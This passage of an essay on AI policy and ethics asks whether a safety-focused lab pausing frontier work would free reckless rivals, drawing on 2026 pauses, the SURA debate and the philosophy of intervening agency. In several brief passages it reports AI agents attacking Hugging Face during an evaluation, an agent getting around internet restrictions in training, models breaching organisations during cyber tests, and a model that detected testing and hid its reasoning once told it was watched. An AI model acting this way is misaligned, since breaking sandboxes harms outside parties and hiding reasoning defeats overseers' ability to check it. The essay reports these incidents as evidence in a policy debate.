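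Karnofsky also disagrees with them about how a pause would look from outside. He expects that Anthropic would seem alarmist and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that they all slowed down, because he thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks a leading company can propose a general slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out. He still thinks a unilateral pause could become the right choice, partly for reasons other than its consequences.

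If Karnofsky is right about these companies, Anthropic cannot be holding them back by persuading them that safety matters. It would have to put them at a disadvantage when they are careless, for example by winning the customers and researchers they want. His view and the GovAI analysis are both forecasts, with no case to draw on in which a leading developer had stopped long enough to show how rivals respond.

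### Setting an example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the company's founders thought they could make AI less dangerous than it would be without Anthropic. He calls their strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible and attractive, giving its competitors reasons to copy them.

A pause, though, should be judged by how rivals would behave if Anthropic stopped now. The company might have greatly improved the industry in its first few years but have little left to add.

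In its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, but credits it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their frameworks.

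The timing fits, although Anthropic was not the only source of the idea. Karnofsky had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop and pitch the idea in 2023, so some companies might have written frameworks even if Anthropic had never published one. A company can also write a framework without becoming much more careful. To show that Anthropic's example restrained a rival, we would need evidence that the rival tested a model for longer, or held one back, because of it.

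Companies can also copy a lab that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. Mowshowitz thinks the broken promises have made it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. These worries are more serious if Anthropic's example is as influential as the company believes, because companies that followed it in adopting frameworks could now add the same loopholes.

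Late in 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Anthropic made this delay unilaterally, although it had declined to promise one in February. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained the February change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

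OpenAI's leaders replied within hours. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. A company can propose future rules without delaying its own work. A few days were also too short to tell whether OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, ignore it or take advantage of the delay.

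It may be hard to tell even later. The Tech Trenches critique *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders know both the original training date and the new one only from Anthropic. The company had already told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A rival that doubts the delay is real, or thinks Anthropic would have needed the time anyway, has less reason to match it.

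### Safety research that other companies use

Amodei also expects competitors to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. The company's best example is its classifiers, programs that check users' requests and a model's answers and block help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to improve them, and that some other companies have since introduced bioweapon-related classifiers "in a similar vein".

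It is good if more models have such filters, whoever thought of them first. But similar filters do not show that other companies used Anthropic's research, since those companies face the same danger and could have developed the filters independently. Clearer evidence of Anthropic's influence would be a rival adopting a published technique soon after it appeared and blocking more dangerous requests as a result.

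Anthropic's own delay seems to have increased the staff available for safety work, at least for a few weeks, which also conflicts with its warning that a developer would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused. According to UA.News, the company moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued. The warning would be more convincing for a pause of several years, because some safety research may need models as capable as those that rivals are building. Which research would be affected depends partly on what the lab stops doing.

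### Influence on law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules. Of the claims about Anthropic's influence, this one comes closest to describing a restraint on an unwilling rival, because a law can bind a company that would not follow Anthropic voluntarily.

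The laws are still a long way from stopping a reckless developer. They have mostly made existing practices mandatory, which fits Karnofsky's experience. He thinks it is much easier to get governments to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried. If he is right, a careful lab helps by showing that a safeguard is affordable, because a rival can't easily tell lawmakers that a precaution would ruin its business while a competitor is taking it and making money. The careful lab may have to keep working at the frontier to show the same about the next safeguard.

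Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead, the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were also unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

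Williams and Freund conclude that if only binding rules can solve the problem that made Anthropic give up its promise, the company should be campaigning harder for them than it has. They wrote this in early 2026, before Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. His proposals may have addressed part of the criticism, but a company can recommend legislation without training the next frontier model.

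### Holding a lead

Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works best for a company in front, because it has more influence over the others. It still works to some extent for a company further back.

A lead also gives a careful lab time to work on safety. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If he is right, the lead allowed Anthropic to delay a powerful model without immediately letting a rival overtake it. The delay protected people from Anthropic's own model but did not necessarily stop anyone else from building a similar one.

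In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that if companies like his did not build the technology, they might leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also thought that building it too fast was reckless. A lead might also be valuable if the worst danger comes from whoever first develops a model powerful enough to overwhelm everyone else, because a careful lab that got there first might be able to defend the public against later models. But if each new company that reaches that level adds its own chance of an accident, the careful lab's lead only determines the order in which the accidents become possible.

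Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks staying ahead is therefore not worth it. Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he believes even its own practices fall far short of what superintelligence would need. He adds that, on Amodei's account, a company could still raise standards from second place.

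### Keeping staff and computing power from rivals

The simplest way a safety-focused lab might hold reckless rivals back is by employing researchers who could otherwise work for them, since this doesn't require anyone to change their attitude to safety.

Amodei says recruitment can also change attitudes at other companies. Many of the people Anthropic hires say they chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice, which would give the other companies a false impression of what researchers want. The effect on safety could still be good, but it would probably fade if a long pause made Anthropic less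 attractive to ambitious recruits.

The only source for this effect is Amodei, a chief executive describing his own recruiting strategy. Rivals' hiring records and safety budgets could confirm it if they showed that a company changed its practices after losing candidates.

Karnofsky expects that a pause would help rivals recruit, but this is also untested, and how many people would leave depends on what the lab offers them. In the delay of late 2026, Anthropic found other work for its engineers. A lab that closed would have no work to offer them, and the cloud companies that rent it chips could rent them to someone else. Even then, some of the staff and chips would go to careful competitors or leave frontier work. A reckless rival gains only the staff and chips that it can attract and could not have obtained otherwise.

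### Pressure on rivals to cut corners

In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) explains why no company wants to slow down first. Every week a company holds a model back, its rivals can release a better one and win over its customers, investors and researchers. This supports the fear that a careful lab would lose ground by pausing. But the careful lab puts the same pressure on reckless rivals when it releases an excellent model. They have to catch up, and can save time by skipping safety tests.

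Rodriguez describes Astra, an OpenAI model that proved extremely good at hacking. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, and they told the company they could not say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition for decisions like this, and she may be right. But the episode does not show which competitors mattered, or whether OpenAI would have waited if Anthropic had stopped.

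According to Rodriguez, OpenAI also updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. The careful lab would not trigger this exception by releasing a model with strong safeguards or by pausing, but a third company could trigger it in either case. Because the second version of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception, one reckless developer could have given both companies grounds to lower their standards. For these exceptions, it may matter more whether any reckless company is near the frontier than whether another careful one is.

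The pressure could become much stronger if AI systems take over AI research. At present, Rodriguez says, a company that paused for a month would give its competitors about a month's advantage. If a competitor could run thousands of automated researchers around the clock, it might do several months' worth of work in that time, and get faster as it went. OpenAI says that its agents already put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Nobody knows how far this will go, as Rodriguez admits, but a careful lab that expects research to be automated has reason to worry more about falling behind, and to ask whether its own work is speeding up that automation.

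### Learning from the leader's models

A company can train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The newsletter ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling the leader's models, a company that drafts can copy methods the leader has already shown to work, buy training data after the price has fallen, read researchers' blog posts or steal secrets.

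ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about 6–7 months behind the US frontier, and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not follow American work in these ways. The first estimate rests mainly on a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. The second draws on a calculation by IFP, a US think tank. The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and IFP calculates from past progress that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, that distillation cuts this lead by half, to about six and a half months.

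The two figures fit together well, though the fit may be closer than the evidence supports. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk estimates that this understates the present gap by about two months, because US companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. If the real gap is nine months and distillation shortens it by six and a half, Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind without it. ChinaTalk also suspects that drafting as a whole shortens the gap by more than distillation alone does. Useful evidence about distillation is scarce, and other estimates of its effect vary widely.

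ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs keep up by using their computing power more efficiently, since labs with more computing power can run more experiments, and efficient methods discovered in China spread to American companies too. US companies are now trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its coding work, because users can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. If the safeguards hold, the estimate will soon overstate what Chinese labs gain by following.

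The leading labs may already determine how fast these labs progress. ChinaTalk gives the example of US companies holding back their new models for six more months. If Chinese labs owe about six months of their progress to American work, they would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between the two countries might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that US companies could use would reduce their lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that this would eliminate the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its own companies more safely than many people think, and without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

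That conclusion is about US companies slowing down together. If Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese labs could keep learning from OpenAI and Google. They have tried to learn from Claude. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges it disclosed in February 2026, and that Alibaba was behind another 151 million in September. These numbers show how much the companies wanted Claude's answers, but not how much slower the companies' progress would be if they had to use another company's model.

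### Telling a barrier from an accelerant

The evidence is better for drafting than for any of the ways Anthropic might restrain its rivals. ChinaTalk's estimate is based on measurements, though converting them to a number of months requires some strong assumptions. We can also check that other companies published frameworks and that legislatures passed laws. The claim that Anthropic caused these changes relies mostly on the company's own account, with some agreement from outsiders, and we have only Amodei's word for the effect of its recruits on other companies. The forecast that rivals would take advantage of a pause also comes from people at Anthropic.

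A lab can also restrain its rivals and help them at the same time. It might persuade a rival to filter dangerous requests while teaching it to build a more dangerous model, or restrain an American company that competes with it for customers and recruits while helping a Chinese one catch up. To find out which effect is stronger, we would have to watch what rivals do when a careful lab pauses.

| What to watch after the pause | If the lab was a barrier | If the lab was an accelerant |
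|---|---|---|
| Rivals' safety tests | Rivals shorten or skip tests they had planned | Rivals take longer, because they have less fear of losing customers |
| Rivals' release dates | Rivals bring forward models they had been holding back | Rivals postpone models they had been rushing |
| Companies that learn from the leader | They keep up their speed and close the gap | They slow down once they have no newer models to learn from |
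| The lab's former staff and chips | They go to companies with weaker safeguards | They leave frontier work, or go to companies that are at least as careful |

These observations mean little without a record of what each rival had planned before it heard about the pause. A company might have lengthened its tests because of an accident or a new law, and one that released a model early might have been ready anyway. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees, could help keep such a record. Anthropic has begun working with some. If its rivals did the same, the evaluators could note how much time a company had set aside for testing and whether it changed its plans when a competitor paused.

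Anthropic's six-week delay is a poor test of the example it sets, because its rivals still had to compete with it. As Tech Trenches points out, the company had released updated versions of two of its leading models only three weeks before the announcement. If OpenAI changes nothing, it may simply have noticed no drop in competition. Anthropic's next policy may be a better test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans a framework on how quickly AI development should proceed. If its influence works as it did in 2023, other companies should publish similar frameworks within a few months, and those that take their frameworks seriously should then delay a model they could have released.

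## Which kinds of pause remove protection

In the autumn of 2026, several writers on AI safety argued about whether a careful lab should pause alone, and much of their disagreement came from picturing different kinds of pause. Anthropic kept selling its models during its six-week delay. A lab that dismissed its staff and switched off its computers would also be pausing, but the public would lose far more.

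### The case against stopping alone

The argument began with *Against SURA*, a post by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander uses it for the view that stopping is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. Under this view, companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if they expect others to continue. Their employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

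Alexander does want a pause that everyone observes. In March, in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocked people who hear every proposal for a mutual pause as a plan to surrender to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) called it reasonable to ask each company to promise to stop if all the others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this, and Anthropic had expressed interest but not committed. If every company kept such a promise, no rival would be left to restrain, and the question of whether a lab had removed a barrier would not arise.

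Alexander's objection to SURA concerns what happens if the global pause, which he calls Plan A, never comes. Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the fallback, Plan C, in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The careful companies first widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably fail and that a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C. A careful lab that stops now gives up the lead it would need later. Since Plan C also includes a pause, Alexander's objection is about timing, and he expects the later pause to do more good.

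How much the lab gives up by pausing depends on what a lead can achieve. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander says a really good version of Plan C has more than a 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it wild to expect companies to solve the problem with a lead of 6–12 months. Mowshowitz thinks Plan C might work if stopgap methods kept AI systems safe long enough for those systems to take over the safety research. But judging by how the labs work now, he thinks they would very likely fail to carry it out.

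Even if Alexander is right about the odds, the months of safety work that Plan C is meant to provide have not yet protected anyone, and the lab has to keep working to secure them. Under McMahan's rule, a lab that gives up those months withdraws its own protection before that protection has taken effect, so it allows harm rather than doing it, though stopping could still be a terrible mistake.

Alexander's analogies suggest that pausing is more like abandoning a post. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace prefers a comparison in which the Mexican government discovers that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a second group is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy.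 He asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too.

A Ukrainian soldier who deserts weakens a defence that is already holding back an invader. If Pace's second militia disbanded, the country would lose a possible defence against the cartels but also be rid of a threat. The careful lab resembles the soldier only if its present work restrains the rival. Insofar as its protection depends on what it plans to do with superintelligence, it is more like the militia, because it is building the thing people fear.

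Buterin objects that Plan C is effectively the same as a cruder ambition to win the race, since people with either aim believe they are the good side and should get there first. He judges conduct by whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way, a test he credits partly to Alexander's own earlier writing. The reckless rival's staff may also think they are the careful ones, and could then follow the same plan. A particular lab may still be right about itself, but it needs better evidence than its own good opinion before it counts its lead as protection for everyone else.

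### Irving's conditional pause

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted this deep in his post. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale experiments too. The lab keeps its people but moves them to products and to alignment, which is research on making models reliably do what people intend. If others don't pause in response, the lab resumes training.

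Irving sees a practical advantage in pausing first. A company acting alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects, whereas an agreement needs a definition that suits everybody. The company can then offer to adapt and strengthen its definition as others join.

This answers much of Alexander's worry. Suppose the careful lab is five months ahead and pauses for three, but the rival carries on. If each month of pausing shortens the lead by about a month, the lab resumes two months ahead and can still attempt Plan C, with less time for the safety work. The rival also gains less by carrying on during a conditional pause than it would if the lab closed for good, because the lab will be competing for customers again within months.

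Irving also disputes Alexander's game theory, arguing that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to get a company to agree to than an unconditional one. A conditional promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' behaviour, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

The same difficulty affects his own plan when the lab has to decide whether to resume. A rival might postpone one model while training another, or stop for reasons unrelated to the lab's pause. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If so, the lab will have trouble telling whether a rival has stopped advancing it. The lab could reduce the problem by announcing when it would resume and what a rival would have to do to count as following its pause, such as letting embedded evaluators confirm that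 no frontier training run was under way.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time, as some people fear, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She means development as a whole, but a single company with shareholders and active competitors would probably face even more pressure to restart.

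### Whether the building is wrong in itself

In a reply published the day before Irving's, Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Although he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong even when they would have better results), he calls building such systems "rather deontologically evil" and rejects the excuse that somebody else would otherwise do it. He accepts that a person might weigh the harms and benefits and decide to build anyway, as long as they don't pretend the act is innocent.

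If Mowshowitz is right, the danger from the rival at most gives the careful lab a reason to do something wrong, and the lab would need to be confident that the danger is real and that its own work reduces it. This raises a difficulty for the last step of Irving's plan, in which the lab goes back to building if nobody else pauses. The rival's refusal to pause may make that work more useful, but Mowshowitz would consider it just as wrong.

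His claim is about building dangerous models, so it gives the lab no reason to stop examining the rival's models or to delete a filter that others use. Alexander describes a stop in which even the safety researchers leave, but this claim supports a narrower one. Mowshowitz also thinks that Alexander and the supporters of SURA differ less in practice than they may seem to. To him, Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in Plan C. He agrees that the world as a whole should work for the pause while preparing for it to fail, but he is less sure that each person or group should do both. He grants that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he tentatively expects more reasonable forms to help even that plan.

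He is more confident that quitting a lab and raising the alarm works. Jasmine Sun writes in *ModelTalk* that a recent post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, spread far beyond the usual audience, and that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were sharing it. A lab that stopped publicly might do the same on a larger scale and add to the pressure for regulation, but it would give up its lead. Sun also points to anger about data centres and to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People were already alarmed when Coxon resigned, so it is hard to say how much a resignation or a pause would achieve when people are less alarmed.

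### Five ways to stop

Some actions that people call pausing, or that a lab might take during a pause, have very different effects on the public's protection. The table applies only if the careful lab's work restrains the rival.

| What the lab does | Protection that ends | Protection that remains | How the lab is related to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes, leaving staff and computing power free to go to rivals | Its lead, its safety research and its checks on rivals' models | Published techniques and existing laws | Mostly stops supplying protection, but removes any working safeguard that it deletes |
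| Stops capability research and keeps safety research | Its lead, gradually | Safety research, checks on rivals and safeguards on models already in use | Stops supplying protection |
| Pauses conditionally | Part of its lead, until it resumes | Safety research and the ability to return to the frontier | Stops supplying protection for a time |
| Delays releases and keeps training | Competition from a newer and safer product | Its technical lead and its safety research | Withholds a product it has not yet supplied |
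| Transfers assets to the rival | Any restraint that depended on those assets | Whatever the lab keeps running | Adds to the rival's means of causing harm |

Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could still use today's as they do now. A lab that closed would also withdraw its existing products and lose the income that pays for its safety research.

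When a lab closes, the public mostly loses help that the lab had to keep supplying. But the lab must also decide what to do with things that would run without it. Suppose it had built a database of known attacks on AI models, which other companies' filters use automatically and a cloud company hosts on a prepaid contract. If the lab deletes the database, it removes a working barrier and so does harm under McMahan's rule. If it hands the database to a public testing body, the barrier stays in place. Whether a closing lab does harm or only allows it can therefore depend on whether it planned its closure.

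A lab that stops only its capability research can avoid this problem, because it still has people to look after what it has built. Its lead shrinks as the rival catches up, but the pause removes no protection that would have lasted without further work. How much research stops depends on what the lab counts as capability research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides for itself what qualifies. Teaching a model to find errors in its own code, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. A lab that called this safety research would keep more of its lead than it appeared to, but its pause would do less to reduce the danger from its own models.

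A conditional pause is morally similar to an unconditional one for as long as it lasts. It removes less protection, because the lab keeps the staff and computers it needs to return, but it still removes some, especially if rivals automate their research while the lab is waiting.

A lab that only delays releases gives up the least protection. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the companies. The lab would lose some customers to rivals and put less pressure on those rivals to match its safeguards, but it could release the model as soon as it was ready.

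For the same reason, delaying a release does little to reduce the danger from models inside the lab. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Delaying a release would not have prevented that attack. A lab that pauses because its own models might cause a catastrophe would usually need to stop training or testing them as well.

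Transferring assets differs in kind from the other four, because the lab gives the rival something. If it sells its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it may provide what the rival lacked. On Foot's account, the lab could then be doing harm, like someone who pushes a rolling ball that would otherwise have stopped. The lab might reach nearly the same result through an ordinary commercial deal, such as selling the rival the remaining years of its contract for rented chips. The lab would then have chosen who gets the chips, whereas the cloud company would make that choice if the lab let the contract lapse.

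What the lab hands over also matters. A lab that gives the rival its filters, its tests for dangerous behaviour and people to install them still helps the rival, and might make the rival's products easier to sell, but it leaves behind protection that can work after the lab has gone. If the lab can sell its chips elsewhere and give its safety tools to everyone, it has little excuse for selling the chips to the rival and withholding the tools.

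### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed in business and kept developing frontier AI in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The halt lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

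In this pause, OpenAI briefly stopped part of its capability work but kept selling its existing models, so the public lost very little protection. The public may not have gained much either. Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading it, which weakened one of the main ways to check whether the model was safe.

Anthropic's pause interrupted some protective work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Cyber evaluations help people find out what a model could do to them, so halting these tests temporarily reduces protection. But the tests had also become dangerous. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says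 Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) had reported on break-ins during misconfigured evaluations. A lab can't stop the danger from an activity that also protects people without interrupting that protection, and a short halt to make the tests safe seems easy to justify.

OpenAI's halt in September was much wider. On 20 September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds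 that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The halt seems to have ended within about two months. By 19 November, when Mowshowitz published *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In early December, his *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. It would be hard to release such a model without testing it. But OpenAI could have done most of the training before September, so we can't tell from the release date when training resumed, or whether the company had the safeguards it said it was waiting for.

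OpenAI's competitors did not visibly stop when it did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Tech Trenches, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google had released two new models by the time of *AI #195*. These releases do not show that either company took advantage of the halt. Opus 5.5 came out two days after the incident that set off the halt, so Anthropic must have prepared it beforehand, and Anthropic would probably have released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 anyway.

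We also can't tell whether anyone followed OpenAI's example. Anthropic announced its suspension less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its two-week halt, but it had break-ins of its own to deal with, so it may not have been imitating OpenAI. A September topic on *ModelTalk* was whether China would slow down too, with the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot "turning the crank". That is commentators' impression of companies that carried on, and it doesn't show what those companies would have done if OpenAI had stopped for a year.

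Investors' reaction was similarly unclear when Anthropic postponed its next training run. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day the delay became news, but Tech Trenches points out that the stock was also joining a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic already had new products on sale, so investors had little reason to leave. The rise is therefore weak evidence against the fear that a pausing lab would struggle to raise money.

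These pauses were too short and too narrow to test whether a careful lab holds back a reckless rival. A rival would be very unlikely to redesign its safety programme because a competitor had stopped some training for two weeks, especially if it expected that competitor to return with a better model. It might behave very differently if the competitor left for good. The pauses also didn't test Irving's proposal, because OpenAI made its rivals no offer. Its condition for resuming training in September concerned its own safeguards, whatever other companies did.

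## How the rival's free choice and the lab's own past affect its responsibility

Whichever way the careful lab pauses, the reckless rival can still choose to keep its safeguards or even stop as well. Boulders and falling men have no such choice, so most of the cases above leave out a fact that the lab would surely mention in its defence. In most of them, the agent also did nothing to create the danger, whereas a lab that has worked at the frontier for years may have helped its rival reach it.

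### Whether the rival's choice excuses the lab

A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a reckless ride and wrecks some property. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, calls this harm "agentially mediated", meaning that one person's conduct made it much more likely that another would voluntarily do something harmful, that the harm would not have happened otherwise, and that the first person knew this or was in a position to know it. If the careful lab restrains its rival, a catastrophe after a pause would seem to fit this description.

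Many people think that someone else's free choice reduces the responsibility of whoever made it possible. English and American law contain versions of this idea. According to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the first person is normally not criminally responsible if a second person steps in freely, deliberately and knowing the facts. The two must not be acting together, and the second must either intend the harm or be "recklessly courting it". A rival that understood the danger and dropped its safeguards anyway would meet these conditions.

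But the lab could escape criminal responsibility and still have acted wrongly. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish admitted that the source of this way of thinking was "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from Samuel Scheffler, calls it "an intuition in search of a foundation".

Probability may partly explain why the rival's free choice would reduce the lab's responsibility. Suppose a pause raises the chance that the rival drops its safeguards by 40 percentage points, and dropping them raises the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The pause then adds 4 points of risk, while the rival's decision adds 10. Bazargan-Forward accepts this reasoning but points out that it doesn't always favour the person who acts first, whose conduct might tempt several people at once. A lab whose pause had this effect on six companies could add more risk than any one of them. Nor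 would this reasoning show that free choice matters in itself, because the same calculation would apply if the catastrophe depended on the weather instead of a rival's decision.

In another version of the bulldozer case, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are expected, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. The wind, like the vandal, is outside the worker's control and turns his carelessness into damage he never wanted. Bazargan-Forward concludes that the vandal's acting against the worker's will does not make the carelessness any less bad. He leaves open whether some other feature of the vandal's choice might.

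Whether the rival's free choice reduces the lab's responsibility probably depends on what the lab had undertaken to do. A night watchman who goes home early can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar chose freely, because his job was to guard against such choices. A neighbour who stops practising the piano late at night has a much better claim to that excuse, even if the playing happened to keep burglars away. The lab would be more like the watchman if it had asked officials to let it deal with the rival, and more like the neighbour if it had simply competed for customers.

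### What the rival does to the lab

Bazargan-Forward is more interested in whether intervening makes the vandal's conduct worse, and he argues that it does. Other things being equal, the vandal commits two wrongs and the worker commits one. Both wrong the owners of the property, but the vandal also wrongs the worker by making him a contributor to the theft of his employer's bulldozer, and so accountable for the damage. The worker does not wrong the vandal, because he did not make her steal the bulldozer.

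Being accountable, in this sense, means that other people may impose burdens on the worker to prevent the harm or compensate its victims, without wronging him. The wind can make him just as liable without wronging him, but he has a claim that the vandal not put him in this position, for three reasons. She would make him liable to these burdens. She could avoid doing so by not taking the bulldozer, which she has a duty not to take anyway. And she would be using what he did for a wrongful purpose that he rejects.

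On this view, a person can be potentially liable even if nobody ever makes him pay. In one of Bazargan-Forward's cases, a shopkeeper sells a rifle to a woman he suspects of planning a crime. She shoots at a politician but misses and kills a bystander, who leaves no estate or friends to compensate. The shopkeeper is still potentially liable, because it would have been permissible to make him pay if that could have done any good. A lab would likewise be potentially liable if it had wrongly freed a rival whose model then killed everyone.

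The lab might not be entitled to complain, though. Bazargan-Forward imagines a man who disposes of his gun collection by throwing it from his car in a high-crime area. Someone picks up one of the guns and commits a murder. The murderer has wronged the man, but the man would be grossly hypocritical to resent it. A lab that sold the rival its chips and then protested the rival's recklessness would be in much the same position.

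On this argument, the rival's conduct is worse, but the lab's is no better and its share of responsibility is no smaller. The argument also applies only if the lab acted wrongly, since Bazargan-Forward is discussing conduct that is wrong because of what it might enable somebody else to do. If the lab was justified in pausing, it would not be liable for the catastrophe in this way, so the rival would not have wronged it by making it liable. The lab therefore can't use the asymmetry to decide whether to pause.

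### If the rival is mistaken

The vandal doesn't intend any damage. Bazargan-Forward assumes throughout that neither person intends the harm, so his asymmetry applies to a reckless rival as well as a malicious one. But he also assumes that the person who intervenes can recognise the risk.

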